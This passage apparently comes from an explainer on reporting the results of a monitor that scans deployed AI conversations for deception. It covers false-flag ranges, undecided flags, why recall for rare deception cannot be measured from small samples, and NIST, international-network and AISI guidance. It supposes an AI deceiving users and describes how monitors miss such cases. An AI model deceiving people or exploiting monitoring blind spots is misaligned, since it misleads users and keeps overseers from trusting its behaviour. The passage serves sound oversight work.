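The statement begins with the month, the unit and the volume because every later number depends on them. If the next report gives 2,000 false flags, a reader can check whether traffic also doubled. The statement gives the false-flag rate as well as the count so that an evaluator can compare this monitor with one at a smaller company.

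The range from 850 to 1,160 assumes that the monitor wrongly flagged 200 of 2 million harmless test conversations, and allows a little extra for chance variation from month to month. The range would be much wider if false flags came in groups, and the last sentence includes that warning.

The total of 1,080 flags lies inside this range, so the total alone is compatible with a month in which the AI deceived nobody. The evidence of deception comes from the 15 conversations in which staff found it, so the statement should include the sample as well as the expected count. The estimate of 50 to 130 assumes that the staff judged correctly, and the company should explain in an appendix how it checked their judgements.

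Staff also need a rule for flagged conversations they can't decide about. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security survey of software that connects AI models to outside tools, counted undecidable flags as false positives. That was a cautious choice because it avoided exaggerating the number of security flaws found. A company that applied the same rule to its own AI would report less misbehaviour, so it should list undecided flags separately.

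The survey also found that the share of false flags varied widely between kinds of flaw. Overall, 44% of the scanner's flags were false, with a 95% interval from 38% to 50%. The share was between 7% and 21% for flaws that the scanner could detect from a simple pattern in the code, and between 76% and 83% for flaws that depended on how the program later used a value. If the company's monitor looked for several kinds of misbehaviour, the statement would need a line for each.

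The sentences about missed cases are the least satisfying part of the specimen, and better wording can't fix them. The survey inspected 120 files that its scanner hadn't flagged. The company would learn almost nothing from reading 120 unflagged conversations, because even if none contained deception, the rule of three would allow for up to 250,000 missed cases in the month. If the monitor had missed 20, staff would have to read about 500,000 unflagged conversations to find one of them. Testing the monitor on staged cases takes less work, but it shows only how well the monitor detects the kinds of deception that staff thought of.

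### Official guidance

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It reports a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods, and no agreement on what to measure. One participant said that recording the uncertainty in monitoring results was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

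NIST has done more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduced draft guidance with a section on analysing and reporting results. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. The same warnings apply to a monthly report that gives a false-flag rate as though it were the false share, or an expected count without a range.

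*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most widely endorsed document. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to the document, evaluators should check any AI model that scans transcripts against human labels on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and not rely on summary statistics alone. The specimen statement follows all of this guidance. But the document doesn't cover how to interpret results, or evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it gives no guidance on whether readers should see a rate or a count.

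The guide by Dubois and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several other organisations, goes into more detail. It recommends reporting precision (the share of flags that are true), recall (another name for the detection rate) and the F1 score, which combines them. It also suggests setting the threshold according to how much of each type of error the evaluator can tolerate. An evaluator who followed the guide would have most of the numbers in the specimen, and could get the expected count by multiplying the false-flag rate by the number of conversations.

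The guide's worked example covers a common behaviour, though, and its methods need adjusting for a rare one. In the example, a scanner for refusals reached an F1 score of 0.998 on a validation set of 400 transcripts, which is excellent for finding out why models failed a cybersecurity test. But even a scanner that wrongly flagged none of 400 harmless transcripts could produce up to 75,000 false flags a month in the invented deployment.

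Recall is even harder to estimate. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to check transcripts the scanner didn't flag as well as those it did, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample from each class. Suppose the company checks 200 flagged conversations and 200 unflagged ones. It will find about 15 true cases in the flagged group and almost certainly none in the other, so recall in the sample will be 100%, even though the monitor missed 20 of the month's 100 true cases. *Same Name, Different Server* reports high recall within its labelled sample but adds that recall for all the code is unknowable. A company using such a sample should publish the precision and leave out the recall.
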